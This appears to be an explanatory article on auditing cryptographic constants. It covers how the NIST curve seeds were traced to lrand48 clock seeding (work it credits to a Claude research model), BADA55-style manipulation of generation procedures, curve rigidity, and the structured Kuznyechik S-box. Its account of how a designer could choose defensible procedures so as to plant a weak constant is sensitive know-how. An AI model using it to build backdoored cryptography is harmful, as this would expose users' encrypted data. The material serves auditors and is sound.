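In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange gave Koblitz and Menezes a more specific answer. According to Valsorda, they described a technique that could have used 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed to target a hypothetical class of only 2^61 weak curves with a prime number of points. At 256 bits, only one acceptable curve in 2^187 would belong to that class. Trying seeds one by one could not find such a curve, so the technique must use the freedom more efficiently. If it works, the class no longer has to be enormous, and the argument that somebody would have noticed it is much weaker. However, the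 technique requires the designer to have at least 70 bits of freedom.

Valsorda also defended the curves by arguing that the NSA did not seem especially good at backdoors, since Dual EC looked suspicious immediately and library authors had to be paid to implement it. This is weak evidence, because a more skilful backdoor would have gone unnoticed.

### The zero bits in the other seeds

In 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude research model to find out how the seeds had been generated. Given no hints, the model found the answer in less than half an hour. It started by assuming that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s pseudorandom generator. Infobae reports that the model wrote a scanner to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published values.

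The first clue came from curves that hardly anyone uses. Besides the five prime-field curves, NIST had standardised five with seeds over binary fields, where the coordinates are strings of bits instead of remainders modulo a prime. Here are the seeds of those five, which Valsorda had included in his bounty announcement, split into 32-bit blocks:

| Curve | Seed in hexadecimal | Blocks starting with a zero bit |
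|---|---|---|
| B-163 | 85E25BFE 5C86226C DB12016F 7553F9D0 E693A268 | 2 of 5 |
| B-233 | 74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3 | 5 of 5 |
| B-283 | 77E2B073 70EB0F83 2A6DD5B6 2DFC88CD 06BB84BE | 5 of 5 |
| B-409 | 4099B5A4 57F9D69F 79213D09 4C4BCD4D 4262210B | 5 of 5 |
| B-571 | 2AA058F7 3A0E33AB 486B0F61 0410C53A 7F132310 | 5 of 5 |

A 32-bit block starts with a zero bit when its first hexadecimal digit is 7 or less, as it is in all 20 blocks of the last four seeds. The C library function lrand48 produces this pattern because it returns 31-bit numbers, which leave the top bit at zero when stored in a 32-bit block.

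A simple calculation gives the same chance of one in 5,810 that Infobae reports for this pattern. A random seed has five leading zero bits with probability 1/32, and the calculation asks how often at least four of the ten NIST seeds would do so. That was a good reason to look closer but not proof, especially as the model was trying 34 combinations. (Searching for many patterns makes it likelier that one will turn up by accident.)

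### Recovering the generator's state

The function lrand48 keeps a secret 48-bit state X. Each call replaces X with 25214903917·X + 11 modulo 2^48 and returns the top 31 bits, so one output leaves 17 bits of the state unknown. For each seed of the binary curves, the model therefore had only 2^17 (131,072) possible states to try, and it found the right one.

The prime-field seeds reveal less of the state. The program that made them took one byte from each output, so each 160-bit seed required 20 calls. Each byte leaves 40 bits of the 48-bit state unknown, but a fixed formula determines each state from the previous one, so all 20 bytes depend on one unknown 48-bit number. The model recovered that number with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. When the formula is written as a lattice, the true values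 of the missing bits correspond to an unusually short vector.

Anyone who knows the state can also run the generator backwards. For example, a small generator that replaces X with 5X + 3 modulo 16 turns 7 into 6. Subtracting 3 from 6 and multiplying by 13 recovers 7, since the result is 39, which is 7 modulo 16. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5 because 5 × 13 = 65, which is 1 modulo 16. The same method works for the 48-bit generator, and the model used it to step back to the point where the program called srand48, the function that sets the starting state.

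The program passed the time to srand48. Unix computers measure time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the P-256 run started from 871,696,354, which was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program then tried each successive group of 20 bytes as a seed. The published P-256 seed is the 1,842nd group, bytes 36,821 to 36,840 of the sequence.

Valsorda calls the generator drand48, while press accounts call it lrand48. The two functions use the same 48-bit state and formula and differ only in whether they return a fraction or a whole number.

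Someone who had guessed the method could have found the seed by brute force, without lattice reduction. Starting the generator from every second of 1997 and producing 36,840 bytes each time takes about 1.2 × 10^12 steps, or 20 minutes at a billion steps a second. People with a financial reason to solve the puzzle had three years to do this, but the story about the phrase led them to look elsewhere. An auditor tracing an unexplained seed should try the standard library generators of the period, started from likely dates, before relying on anyone's recollection.

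### Why a full match settles the origin

A generator with a 48-bit state can produce at most 2^48 different 20-byte sequences. There are 2^160 possible 20-byte seeds, so the chance that the generator could produce a randomly chosen one is at most 2^48/2^160 = 2^−112, or about one in 5 × 10^33. Trying 34 combinations of generators raises this bound only to about 2^−107.

Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports ten matches in which a recovered state reproduced all 160 bits of its seed, though one would have been decisive.

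The dates are separate evidence. When srand48 sets the state, it puts the time in the top 32 bits and a fixed number in the bottom 16. Anyone who runs the generator backwards soon reaches a state with that fixed number, because the bottom 16 bits cycle through all 65,536 possible values, so reaching one proves little. But the top 32 bits of a state found this way would usually give an implausible date. Only one 32-bit number in 68 corresponds to a time in 1997 or 1998, and all six runs that produced the prime-field seeds started in those years, between 7:52 a.m. and 9:52 p.m. local time at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland.

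Anyone can check the result without relying on Anthropic's word. The ten authors published their code, and news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that their paper lists the timestamps and candidate numbers. Valsorda has also published his own version in Go. He has said he wanted suspicion of the curves put to rest, but this hardly matters because anyone can run the short calculation and see whether it reproduces the published seeds. His published output covers only the prime-field curves. He says that Anthropic also explained the binary curves, but that nobody uses them.

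Valsorda's response is also the strongest statement of confidence from a cryptographer since the discovery. He now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular alternative designed by Bernstein. The reconstruction alone would not justify that recommendation, which he bases partly on better formulas for adding points and on software with formally verified arithmetic. Anthropic says more modestly that most researchers already trusted the curves and that nobody needs to change anything.

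### The acceptable curves that the program passed over

Accounts of the discovery differ on whether the program published the first acceptable curve it found. The news.at article states that it did, but later names candidate 876 as a valid P-256 candidate that was skipped. The output of Valsorda's program, summarised below, shows that the first statement is wrong. The curves whose names begin with "prime" are examples from X9.62 that NIST did not adopt.

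| Start of run (UTC) | Published curves and their candidate numbers | Acceptable candidates not published |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) | 36, 1,562, 2,491, 2,682, 2,863 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) | 2,198, 5,405 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 (1,136) | none |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 (1,842) | 876 |
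| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 (2,688) | none |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 (7,026) | 777, 1,485, 5,736 |

These are the candidates that remain after applying the X9.62 rules and one undocumented rule. Valsorda inferred that the program also rejected any curve whose number of points had more bits than p. This rule makes no difference for P-256, because p is far enough below 2^256 that no curve can have 2^256 points. Of the 21 candidates that pass, the NSA supplied 10 and left out 11.

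Nobody has explained the omissions. Valsorda suggests that the program may have used the same generator while checking a curve, using up output that would have produced other candidates, but the gaps are not regular. He also suggests a bug that gave the wrong answer about half the time. Such a bug is plausible because point counting on curves of this size was at the limit of what was feasible in 1997.

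Deliberate selection fits the pattern less well. The program skipped acceptable candidates for the 239-bit example curves about as often as for the curves NIST adopted, although a saboteur would have had little reason to be selective about examples. For P-384 and P-521, the published candidate was the only acceptable one up to the point where the run ended. Enter.co reports that Anthropic also considers malicious selection implausible. Still, the table can't rule it out for a single curve.

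### Was 1,842 an unusually long search?

In 2023 Valsorda estimated a 99 per cent chance of finding P-256 before candidate 1,175. P-256 was actually candidate 1,842, which might look as if somebody had kept searching past the first usable curves.

Most of the difference comes from step 4. Valsorda had assumed that about one hash in 256 would give a usable curve. Since half of all hashes give no b, the rate is closer to one in 540, or a little lower, because prime numbers become rarer as numbers get longer. His later results agree, with 10 of 4,890 candidates acceptable, or one in 489, across the P-256 run and the run for the 239-bit examples.

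At a rate of one in 540, a run of 1,842 candidates should contain between three and four acceptable curves. The P-256 run contained two, counting the published one. The second acceptable curve takes at least this long to appear in about one run in seven, so the length of the search is unremarkable. But the program did not stop at the first acceptable curve, candidate 876, and that does need explaining.

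### The freedom that remains

A designer who wanted a weak curve could still have run the program many times with different starting times and kept the best result. According to news.at, there is no indication of how often the program ran. An auditor therefore has to count every starting time the designer could have used and every acceptable candidate they could have picked from a run.

A year has 31.5 million seconds, or about 2^25. The table below compares the first section's estimate of barely 30 bits with a narrower and a wider assumption.

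| What the designer could choose for P-256 | Freedom | Smallest weak class worth searching for |
|---|---|---|
| Any second between the first and last known runs, and either of the first two acceptable candidates | 26 bits | 2^222 curves |
| Any second of 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates | 30 bits | 2^218 curves |
| The same, with any of 34 generator combinations | 35 bits | 2^213 curves |

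The last row matters because the NSA did not announce its method in advance, and people would probably have found another common generator just as ordinary. Even so, the total is half the 70 bits that Bernstein and Lange's technique required, and Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out their technique completely.

Using all this freedom would also have taken a lot of computation. To compare 2^30 acceptable curves, a designer would have to count the points on about 270 times that many curves. At one minute per count, this would take a single processor more than 500,000 years. Discarding unsuitable curves early would reduce this time, but the designer would also need time to test for the secret weakness.

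The reconstruction doesn't exclude a weakness that affects, say, one curve in a million, which a designer with 26 bits of freedom could easily find. The only defence against this is still the Koblitz–Menezes argument, which is strongest here because other researchers are less likely to miss a more common weakness.

### The B-163 seed and the base points

The seed of the binary curve B-163 remains unexplained. Three of its five blocks start with a one bit, so it can't consist of five 31-bit outputs stored the way the other four binary seeds were. news.at adds that those four seeds appear to start from half the clock value, but doesn't explain why. The unexplained seed would matter to an auditor of an old system that uses B-163, but it has no bearing on P-256, whose seed has its own complete match.

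Nobody knows how the NSA chose the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 either. news.at reports that the base points of P-192 and five other example curves came from the random-number generator in FreeLIP, Arjen Lenstra's library for large-number arithmetic. The seed procedure does not cover base points, so an auditor can't check them by recomputing b. This doesn't matter for key agreement, where all base points are equally strong, but it could matter in a protocol like Dual EC, which needs two points with no known relation between them.

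## Counting the choices the designer had

Even after researchers traced the P-256 seed to a clock, reviewers had to assume the NSA had about 30 bits of freedom in choosing it. To reduce this freedom, a designer can use a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, such as the digits of pi. Reviewers then have to count the other sources and methods they would have found just as convincing.

### Constants from familiar sources

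The name comes from magicians who show an empty sleeve before a trick. Three hash functions (MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256, which belongs to the SHA-2 family) and the cipher Blowfish took theirs from ordinary mathematical functions:

| Algorithm | Source | Calculation for the first constant | In hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Sines of 1 to 64, in radians | 2^32 × sin(1) = 3,614,090,360 | D76AA478 |
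| SHA-1 | Square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10 | 2^30 × √2 = 1,518,500,249 | 5A827999 |
| SHA-256 | Cube roots of the first 64 primes, without the whole part | 2^32 × 0.259921… = 1,116,352,408 | 428A2F98 |
| Blowfish | Pi minus 3 | 2^32 × 0.141592… = 608,135,816 | 243F6A88 |

The calculations drop the fractional part of the result. Even experts don't always do this check. Peter Gutmann (2026), in *mathematical constants*, a discussion on the Cryptography mailing list, asked whether anyone had ever verified the SHA-2 values. A contributor posting as rcs described how to do the calculation by hand by multiplying the fraction by 16, writing down the whole part as a hexadecimal digit, and repeating with the remaining fraction. For pi minus 3, this gives 2.265, 4.248, 3.964 and 15.416, so the digits are 2, 4, 3 and F.

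Square roots are even easier to check, because one can square them. Several ciphers use the constant 9E3779B9, which is 2^32 times the fractional part of the golden ratio. Adding 1/2 to that fractional part gives half the square root of 5. Pierre Abbat, who started the discussion, squared the sum and got almost exactly 5/4.

A successful check shows that the constant matches its stated source, but not why the designer picked that source. Aumasson points out in *10 Backdoors up my Sleeve* that nobody outside the NSA knows why SHA-1 uses 2, 3, 5 and 10 instead of 2, 3, 5 and 7, or why it uses square roots instead of logarithms. A handful of such alternatives adds only a few bits of freedom, but a designer who can start at any of the first million digits of pi gains about 20 bits. Reviewers should therefore not accept an unexplained starting point.

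### Brainpool's rules and the BADA55 curves

Mathematical constants became a popular alternative to the unexplained NIST seeds. In 1999 the cryptographer Michael Scott, who raised the possibility that the NSA had searched for a weak curve, suggested taking the coefficient b from the digits of pi and adding 1 until the curve had a prime number of points. Brainpool, a German consortium, used a similar approach for the curves it published in 2005. It took a seed from the bits of e, hashed it to get the coefficients a and b, and incremented the seed until a curve passed its tests.

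Bernstein and colleagues estimated how many other procedures reviewers would have accepted, based on past behaviour. Reviewers had not objected to sines in MD5, roots in SHA-1 and SHA-2, the golden ratio in the cipher RC5 or 1/π in the cipher ARIA, so they assumed that cos(1) would also pass. They limited themselves to 17 such numbers and their reciprocals, and left out sources like the U.S. Declaration of Independence, which the designer of the cipher NewDES had used. They did not survey any reviewers, so their estimate relies on a guess about what reviewers would accept, though a fairly cautious one.

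The researchers then listed defensible ways to carry out each step of a procedure like Brainpool's:

| Choice | Options they used | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source constant | about 34 | π, e, √2, cos(1), and reciprocals |
| Where to start reading its bits | about 2 | At the first 1 bit, or just after the point |
| Truncating or rounding | 1.5 on average | Rounding changes the last bit about half the time |
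| Hash function | 10 | Versions of SHA-3 and its predecessor Keccak |
| Counter | 9 | 16, 24, 32 or 64 bits, before or after the constant |
| Length of the hash input | 6 | 160, 256 or 512 bits |
| Byte order | 2 | Most or least significant byte first |
| How to get a and b from one seed | 8 | Flip every bit, or rotate the seed by one byte |

Multiplying these gives about 880,000 procedures, close to the 2^20 that the researchers report. They used the string BADA55, anywhere in the coefficient a, to represent a secret weakness. In their main example, a had 128 hexadecimal digits, so the string could start in 123 places, and the chance that a procedure would produce it was 123 in 2^24, or one in 136,000. A designer with 2^20 procedures to try should therefore find about eight that produce the string. The search took the researchers a few hours on a computer cluster.

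The researchers published one of the successful procedures as if it were an honest proposal. It puts a 32-bit counter in front of 128 bits of cos(1), hashes the result with SHA3-512 to get a, then flips every bit of the input and hashes again to get b. The counter goes up until a curve passes the security tests, which happens at 184. The designer has a respectable reason for each step. For example, SHA-3 was the newest standard, and flipping the bits avoids an embarrassing overlap that Brainpool's method creates between a and b. A second procedure, which starts from e, also produces the target string. The researchers included it to show that they had chosen the string in advance rather than noticing it afterwards.

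By 2014, Bernstein and colleagues had concluded that rules like Brainpool's let a designer aim for a one-in-a-million weakness. A designer with 2^20 procedures to choose from has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. They estimate that varying the prime and the curve's shape as well would give more than 2^30 procedures. They do not claim that Brainpool or anyone else cheated in this way.

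### The order of the tests

While reimplementing Brainpool's rules, the researchers found that the procedure in the 2005 standard does not produce any of the standard's curves below 512 bits. An internet document published a few years later gives a procedure that does produce them. The two differ in what happens when a candidate b is a square modulo p, which Brainpool does not allow. The 2005 procedure searches for a new a, while the later one keeps a and tries the next b.

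Either order of the tests would be easy to defend, and the two orders lead to different curves. Bernstein and his co-authors found no earlier mention of the mismatch between the written procedure and the published curves, so it seems few people had tried to regenerate the curves from the standard. An auditor should run the written procedure before counting its alternatives, and include the order of the tests among the choices.

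### Microsoft's curves without a hash

Hashing helps a dishonest designer because any small change to the input gives an unrelated constant. Calculating pi to 100 digits or 200 makes no difference if the designer copies its first 128 bits directly, but hashing the digits as text gives a different constant in each case.

In 2014 Joppe Bos, Craig Costello, Patrick Longa and Michael Naehrig proposed a set of curves generated without a hash, usually known as the Microsoft NUMS ("nothing up my sleeve") curves. Their method takes the first suitable prime and then the smallest coefficient that gives a curve meeting the stated criteria. A later internet draft by the four and two co-authors claimed that the process offered no opportunities for manipulation.

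The 2015 version of the BADA55 study disputes that by counting the criteria a designer could have defended:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Security level | 4 |
| Exact size of the prime | 8 |
| Form of the prime | 8 |
| Remainder of the prime when divided by 4 | 2 |
| Meaning of "smallest" (as a whole number, or as a power of a fixed number) | 2 |
| Shape of the curve and allowed number of points | 24 |
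| Rule for the twist | 3 |
| Whether to fix the prime or the coefficient first | 2 |
| Whether the curve has more or fewer than p points | 2 |

The product is 294,912, or 18.2 bits. With that many choices, a designer would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand weakness, which supports the researchers' claim that a designer could target such a weakness.

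The evidence is weaker here than for Brainpool, because the researchers only multiplied the numbers of options together and did not generate the curves. They could not embed their usual string, since the smallest acceptable coefficient is too small to contain it, and offered to take on a different challenge instead. Some combinations of options may also produce the same curve. The factor of 4 for security levels applies only if the designer can decide which levels to standardise. A designer who must supply a 256-bit curve has at most 73,728 options, or 16.2 bits.

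Bernstein designed Curve25519, which competed with the Brainpool and Microsoft curves. Anyone can check the multiplication, but deciding which options are defensible takes judgement.

### A worked count

Suppose a company submits a cipher with four 32-bit constants. It says that it wrote the first 100 digits of pi as text, hashed them with SHA-256 and cut the first 128 bits of the output into four pieces. Three reviewers go through the steps and write down how many alternatives they would have accepted with equally little fuss:

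| Choice | The company's version | Strict reviewer | Middle reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source number | Pi | 2 | 6 | 34 |
| Number of digits | 100 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Treatment of the leading 3 and the point | Keeps the 3, drops the point | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Text format | Decimal digits | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hash function | SHA-256 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Byte order | Most significant first | 1 | 2 | 2 |
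| **Procedures** | | **32** | **2,304** | **195,840** |
| **Freedom in bits** | | **5.0** | **11.2** | **17.6** |
| **Chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness** | | **0.003%** | **0.2%** | **18%** |

The rarest property that the company could reasonably have aimed for is therefore one shared by one in 32, one in 2,304 or one in 195,840 values, depending on the reviewer. At those odds, the company would have had about a 63 per cent chance of finding a value with the property. For a 99 per cent chance, it would have needed a more common property, one in 500 by the middle reviewer's count.

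The lenient column is not absurd, since its 34 sources and 10 hash functions come from the BADA55 study and its 12 lengths and 8 formats come from Aumasson. He wrote a program that generates 1,990,656 sets of four constants, or 20.9 bits. His total is higher mainly because he includes 72 hashing methods, 48 of which are settings of a single password-hashing function. He admits that some of his choices aren't very plausible, and that what convinces an ordinary user may not convince a cryptographer.

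Arguing about individual options usually makes little difference. Adding an eleventh hash function to the lenient column raises the total by only a tenth, or 0.14 bits. Forgetting a row is more serious, since missing a choice with four options leaves 2 bits out of the count. The reviewers should therefore spend their time looking for unlisted steps, such as the order in which the company assigns the four pieces.

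They may also reach the same decision from different counts. If a weakness affects one in a million constants, and they want the chance that any available procedure produces a weak one to stay below 1 per cent, they can accept about 10,000 procedures, or 13.3 bits. The strict and middle reviewers would then both accept the constants. The company could reassure the middle reviewer further by leaving out the hash and using the bits of pi directly. The only remaining choices would be the source, the leading 3 and the byte order, which allow 24 procedures, or 4.6 bits.

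### Familiar texts, and whether the search is worth worrying about

The 2026 mailing-list discussion began when Abbat asked for a place to collect mathematical constants for this purpose. Gutmann preferred well-known text, such as "Friends, Romans, countrymen", because people can recognise it, whereas they mostly have to trust that the hexadecimal digits of a famous irrational number are right. A designer who needed random-looking bits could hash the text.

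Christian Huitema objected that there are thousands of well-known texts and that an attacker could try them all. Michael Kjörling explained that an attacker could download the books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and run the opening sentences of each through several hash functions until one output had the property the attacker wanted. The published explanation would then name a book, a number of sentences and a hash function, and readers could easily verify it without becoming suspicious.

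If the middle reviewer would have accepted an opening passage from any of 10,000 works, at any of 10 lengths, those 100,000 options replace the 48 ways of choosing and writing out a number in the worked count. The total rises from 2,304 to 4.8 million procedures, or 22.2 bits, which is enough for the designer to find a constant with a weakness that affects one in a million.

Gutmann accepted the point, but replied that an attacker could work through a catalogue of irrational numbers in the same way. He also thought people were worrying about an imaginary threat, since an intelligence agency has easier ways to read traffic. He later asked how many attacks had come from backdoored constants and how many from ordinary programming errors such as buffer overflows. He left out Dual EC because nobody has published its secret number.

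That is a good argument for fixing buffer overflows first, but it is weaker evidence that nobody chooses constants dishonestly, because an attacker with a working backdoor has every reason to keep it out of the record. A count like the one above also takes an afternoon at most, so it barely delays other security work.

Jerry Leichter wondered why designers want their own constants at all. If the values really don't matter, everybody could use the same ones, and a new designer would have nothing to choose. He noted that the claim of innocence gets weaker as each designer picks a different source. (He and another contributor also suggested taking the values from a public random source or a joint ceremony.)

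### Rigidity

A generation procedure is rigid if it is fully explained and leaves the designer almost no choice. Designers often achieve this by stating their criteria and taking the smallest value that meets them.

Curve25519 has the equation y² = x³ + Ax² + x modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, with A = 486,662. Bernstein explained when he published it in 2006 that he wanted a small A for speed, with A − 2 divisible by 4. He also required the curve and its twist to each have a number of points equal to 4 or 8 times a prime. The smallest values that qualified were 358,990, 464,586 and 486,662. He rejected the first two because each gave a prime slightly below 2^252, so a user's secret key could in theory equal that prime, and he did not want to discuss how software should handle that case.

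A reviewer who finds this last reason unnecessary would count three possible values of A, or 1.6 bits. That is still too little freedom for a designer to find a rare weakness, unless the weakness happened to affect these particular curves.

The curve secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses for signatures, is y² = x³ + ax + b with a = 0 and b = 7. Its designers set a to 0 because this allows faster calculation, and 7 is the smallest positive b for which the number of points is prime. For b from 1 to 6, the number of points is divisible by 2, 3 or 109,903, which anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm.

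The prime for secp256k1 is 2^256 − 2^32 − 977. A designer who wanted the largest prime below 2^256 would have used 2^256 − 189, so reviewers have to ask why this designer subtracted 2^32 first. The form suits computers that work with 32 bits at a time, but it is one of several that reviewers would have accepted, so the prime is less rigid than the coefficient.

Designers can generate primes for ordinary Diffie–Hellman in a similar way. Gutmann contrasts the unexplained primes of RFC 5114 with those of two other internet standards, RFC 2409 and RFC 3526, whose authors published how they had generated them. The 2048-bit prime in RFC 3526, for example, is

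p = 2^2048 − 2^1984 − 1 + 2^64 × (⌊2^1918 × π⌋ + 124,476),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula fills the middle of the number with bits of pi and sets the first and last 64 bits to 1. The designers then increased the counter until both p and (p − 1)/2 were prime. They still had to choose pi and the number of fixed bits, but they had far less freedom than someone who can publish any prime.

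### Choosing the criteria

A designer who must take the smallest value that meets the criteria can still choose the criteria, as the two popular curves above show. SafeCurves, a website that Bernstein runs with Tanja Lange, requires the complex-multiplication discriminant to exceed 2^100 in absolute value. For secp256k1 it is −3, because a is set to 0. A designer therefore had to choose between the SafeCurves rule and the faster calculation. The only published attacks related to a small discriminant modestly improve on the general method for a few curves, so experts can reasonably take either side.

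Bernstein and his co-authors reply that public requirements for speed rule out most alternatives. In their account of the Microsoft curves, a designer can justify a slower prime by saying it simplifies square roots, or a slower equation by citing compatibility. If users insist on the fastest curve at a given security level, these excuses no longer work. The designer has to publish software and let others time it on many kinds of processor.

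The researchers estimate that fewer than 80 primes would survive such a comparison. Each could be paired with 12 defensible combinations of security criteria, giving fewer than 960 curves, or just under 10 bits of choice. A designer limited to these curves would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding one with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. The estimate is rough because nobody has written and timed fast software for every prime on the list.

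Speed is a useful criterion because outsiders can measure it, but using it still takes some judgement. One curve may be fastest on phones and another on servers, so somebody has to decide which matters more. The fastest option can also change. The designers of the NIST curves chose a = −3 for speed, and researchers later found faster forms of equation. Bernstein and his co-authors say they know of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve.

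Even allowing only one choice would have a drawback. Jon Callas (2026), who helped design the cipher Threefish, argued in the mailing-list discussion that designers can't both insist on one option and look for the most secure one. If the agreed constant turns out to be weaker than another, the rule prevents designers from switching. An adversary might also argue for a familiar constant because it is secretly the weakest.

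Callas and his colleagues needed constants for Threefish that mixed the data well, so they searched for them with a program that repeatedly varied and selected candidates. They seeded its pseudorandom generator with a simple value and published the process, but admitted that this could not prove they had hidden nothing. Their approach makes sense where some constants are measurably better than others. An auditor then has to count the seeds and scoring rules the designers could have used, and repeat the search to see whether it produces the published constants.

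## Testing a constant for hidden structure

Designers sometimes don't explain where a constant came from, or give an explanation that reviewers doubt. An auditor can still generate many values by the procedure the designer claims to have used, then check whether the actual constant is unusual among them.

The number of simulated values limits what this comparison can show. If none of N simulated values has the oddity, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the procedure produces it less often than 3 times in N. A million simulations therefore can't show that the probability is lower than about one in 330,000. To show that, the auditor has to count how many of the possible values share the oddity.

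### The substitution table in two Russian standards

The Russian standard hash function Streebog (2012) and standard cipher Kuznyechik (2015) share a substitution table, or S-box, called π, which replaces each byte with another. S-boxes matter because they are usually the only part of a cipher that an attacker can't describe with simple linear equations. The designers published the 256 entries of π without saying how they had found them.

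In 2018, when national standards bodies asked about the table's origin, two editors of the Kuznyechik proposal replied to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) wrote that π came from a pseudorandom search in 2007 and that "no secret structure was enforced". The search used five criteria, including resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis, the two standard attacks on ciphers. *ISO Update* (Perrin, 2020) reports that the designers said privately that they had used a Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard way of putting a list into random order, and had lost the program.

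Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a short formula that reproduces the whole table. It relies on a special multiplication in which the product of two bytes is again a byte. To double a byte, a program shifts its bits one place to the left and, if this gives nine bits, combines the result with hexadecimal 11D by XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Multiplying four bytes by 98 in this way and looking up the results in π shows part of the pattern:

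| Input x | 98 times x | π(x) | π(98 times x) | XOR of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 2D | DD | 01 | DC |
| 04 | 5A | CF | 13 | DC |
| 08 | B4 | FB | 27 | DC |
| 10 | 75 | E9 | 35 | DC |

In a random table, the last three rows would agree with the first about once in 17 million tries. In π, twelve more rows also agree. The 255 non-zero bytes fall into 17 groups of 15, and multiplying a byte by 98 moves it to another place in its group. For 16 of the groups, the output is the XOR of a part that depends only on the group and a part that depends only on the place within it. A separate simple rule covers the remaining group and the zero byte.

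Perrin calls a table of this kind a TKlog. To specify one, a designer picks one of 16 versions of the byte multiplication, one of about 2^38.3 rules for the part that depends on the group, and one of 15! (about 2^40.3) orders for the places. This gives about 2^82.6 possible TKlogs. Since 256 bytes can be arranged in 256! (about 2^1684) ways, a random arrangement is a TKlog with probability about 2^−1601. *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness* (Perrin and Bonnetain, 2019) compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

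### The designers' objections

The designers insisted that the structure was a coincidence. They argued, among other things, that cryptographers have published so many kinds of structured table that a random table could easily match one of them. They put the total at about 2^1488 structured tables and described this as approaching the number of all tables. But there are about 2^1684 tables in all, so even by the designers' count, a random table has at most one chance in 2^196 of matching any of the published structures.

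Another calculation doesn't require a list of possible structures. Programmers competing to print the table π with the shortest possible code got it down to 165 characters of C, or 1,155 bits. There are fewer than 2^1156 programs of that length or shorter, so they can print fewer than one in 2^528 of all possible tables. In *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, a talk to internet engineers, Perrin (2019) cites a 78-byte machine-code version, which lowers the bound to one in 2^1059. The designers objected that a short program reflects a property of C, not of π. That would be a fair objection if someone had designed the language around the table, but C is more than thirty years older than π.

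The designers also argued that a search for a table with good resistance to attack will produce structure. Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019), in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, introduced a measure that helps to test this. A table's anomaly is a if about one random table in 2^a does at least as well on some property. Perrin's slides give these values for resistance to the two standard attacks:

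| Table | How the designers made it | Differential anomaly | Linear anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, the most widely used cipher | Published formula | 7,382 | 3,329 |
| Kalyna, a Ukrainian cipher (one of its tables) | Repeated small improvements | 104 | 236 |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog | Disputed | 81 | 34 |
| Skipjack, an NSA cipher | Unpublished | 0.2 | 54 |
| MD2, an old hash function | Random | 1.4 | 0.1 |

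The AES values can't be literally true, since no table can be rarer than one in 2^1684, so they only show that the AES table is far outside the random range. Kuznyechik's value is more informative. Someone shuffling tables at random would need about 2^81 attempts to match its table's resistance to differential attacks, more than anyone could have made in 2007. Repeatedly improving a table could have reached that level, as the Kalyna table shows, but that isn't the shuffle the designers described. Repeated improvement also doesn't explain why the result would be a TKlog.

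Perrin tried assuming the opposite, that the designers had started with the structure. He generated a million random TKlogs and found none that beat π on the main measure for either attack. Among those that equalled it, π was typical in its finer details. The designers could therefore have worked out the best values a TKlog can reach and picked at random from the TKlogs that reach them. He could not think why they would want a TKlog, since simpler tables based on logarithms score higher on both anomalies.

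This process would fit a very loose reading of "pseudorandom search". Perrin's Q&A page, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, compares it to a friend who promises five random numbers below a million, produces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and then explains that he rolled dice. The friend's promise was technically true, but it left out that the numbers could only range from 1 to 6.

The designers also pointed out that the AES table has a structure, but the AES designers never claimed that their table was random. They published the formula and their reasons for it, and noted that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could substitute another table.

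### The search for an attack

Perrin did not find a way to attack either algorithm through π, but he was concerned because a known type of backdoor uses similar groups. Arnaud Bannier and his colleagues had built a backdoored cipher whose table sends groups of inputs to groups of outputs, and whose other steps preserve the groups whatever the key is. Their groups consist of bytes related by XOR, so they stay together when a key is added by XOR. The input groups of π consist of bytes related by multiplication, and adding a key breaks them up.

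Perrin is still more worried about Streebog than about Kuznyechik. Streebog's byte-mixing step uses the same multiplication as π, so it sends some groups to other groups. The designers specified this step as a 64-by-64 grid of bits and did not mention that an 8-by-8 grid of bytes describes it completely. Kuznyechik's mixing step uses a different multiplication, and the pattern does not seem to persist through it.

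*On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) tested whether the structure helps a generalised attack that looks for a property surviving every round, and found that it does not. This rules out one way of using the structure, but Perrin's question about Streebog remains open.

In July 2025, however, Stănică, Dutta and Mandal claimed in *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher* to have detected non-random behaviour in the full cipher. They multiplied parts of an input by a constant, encrypted the original and the altered input, and compared selected parts of the results. Some patterns appeared up to 1.7 times as often as they should. After correcting for the number of patterns they had tried, they reported a probability as low as 0.00185 that chance would produce such a result.

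This would be a distinguisher, which can tell the cipher's output from random data but cannot recover keys or messages. The evidence for it is fairly weak. The whole computation took about 21 hours on a laptop, so anyone can repeat the most promising tests with new keys. A real bias would soon give a probability far below 0.00185, while a chance result would disappear. Without such a repetition, the claim justifies more tests but not the conclusion that Kuznyechik is broken.

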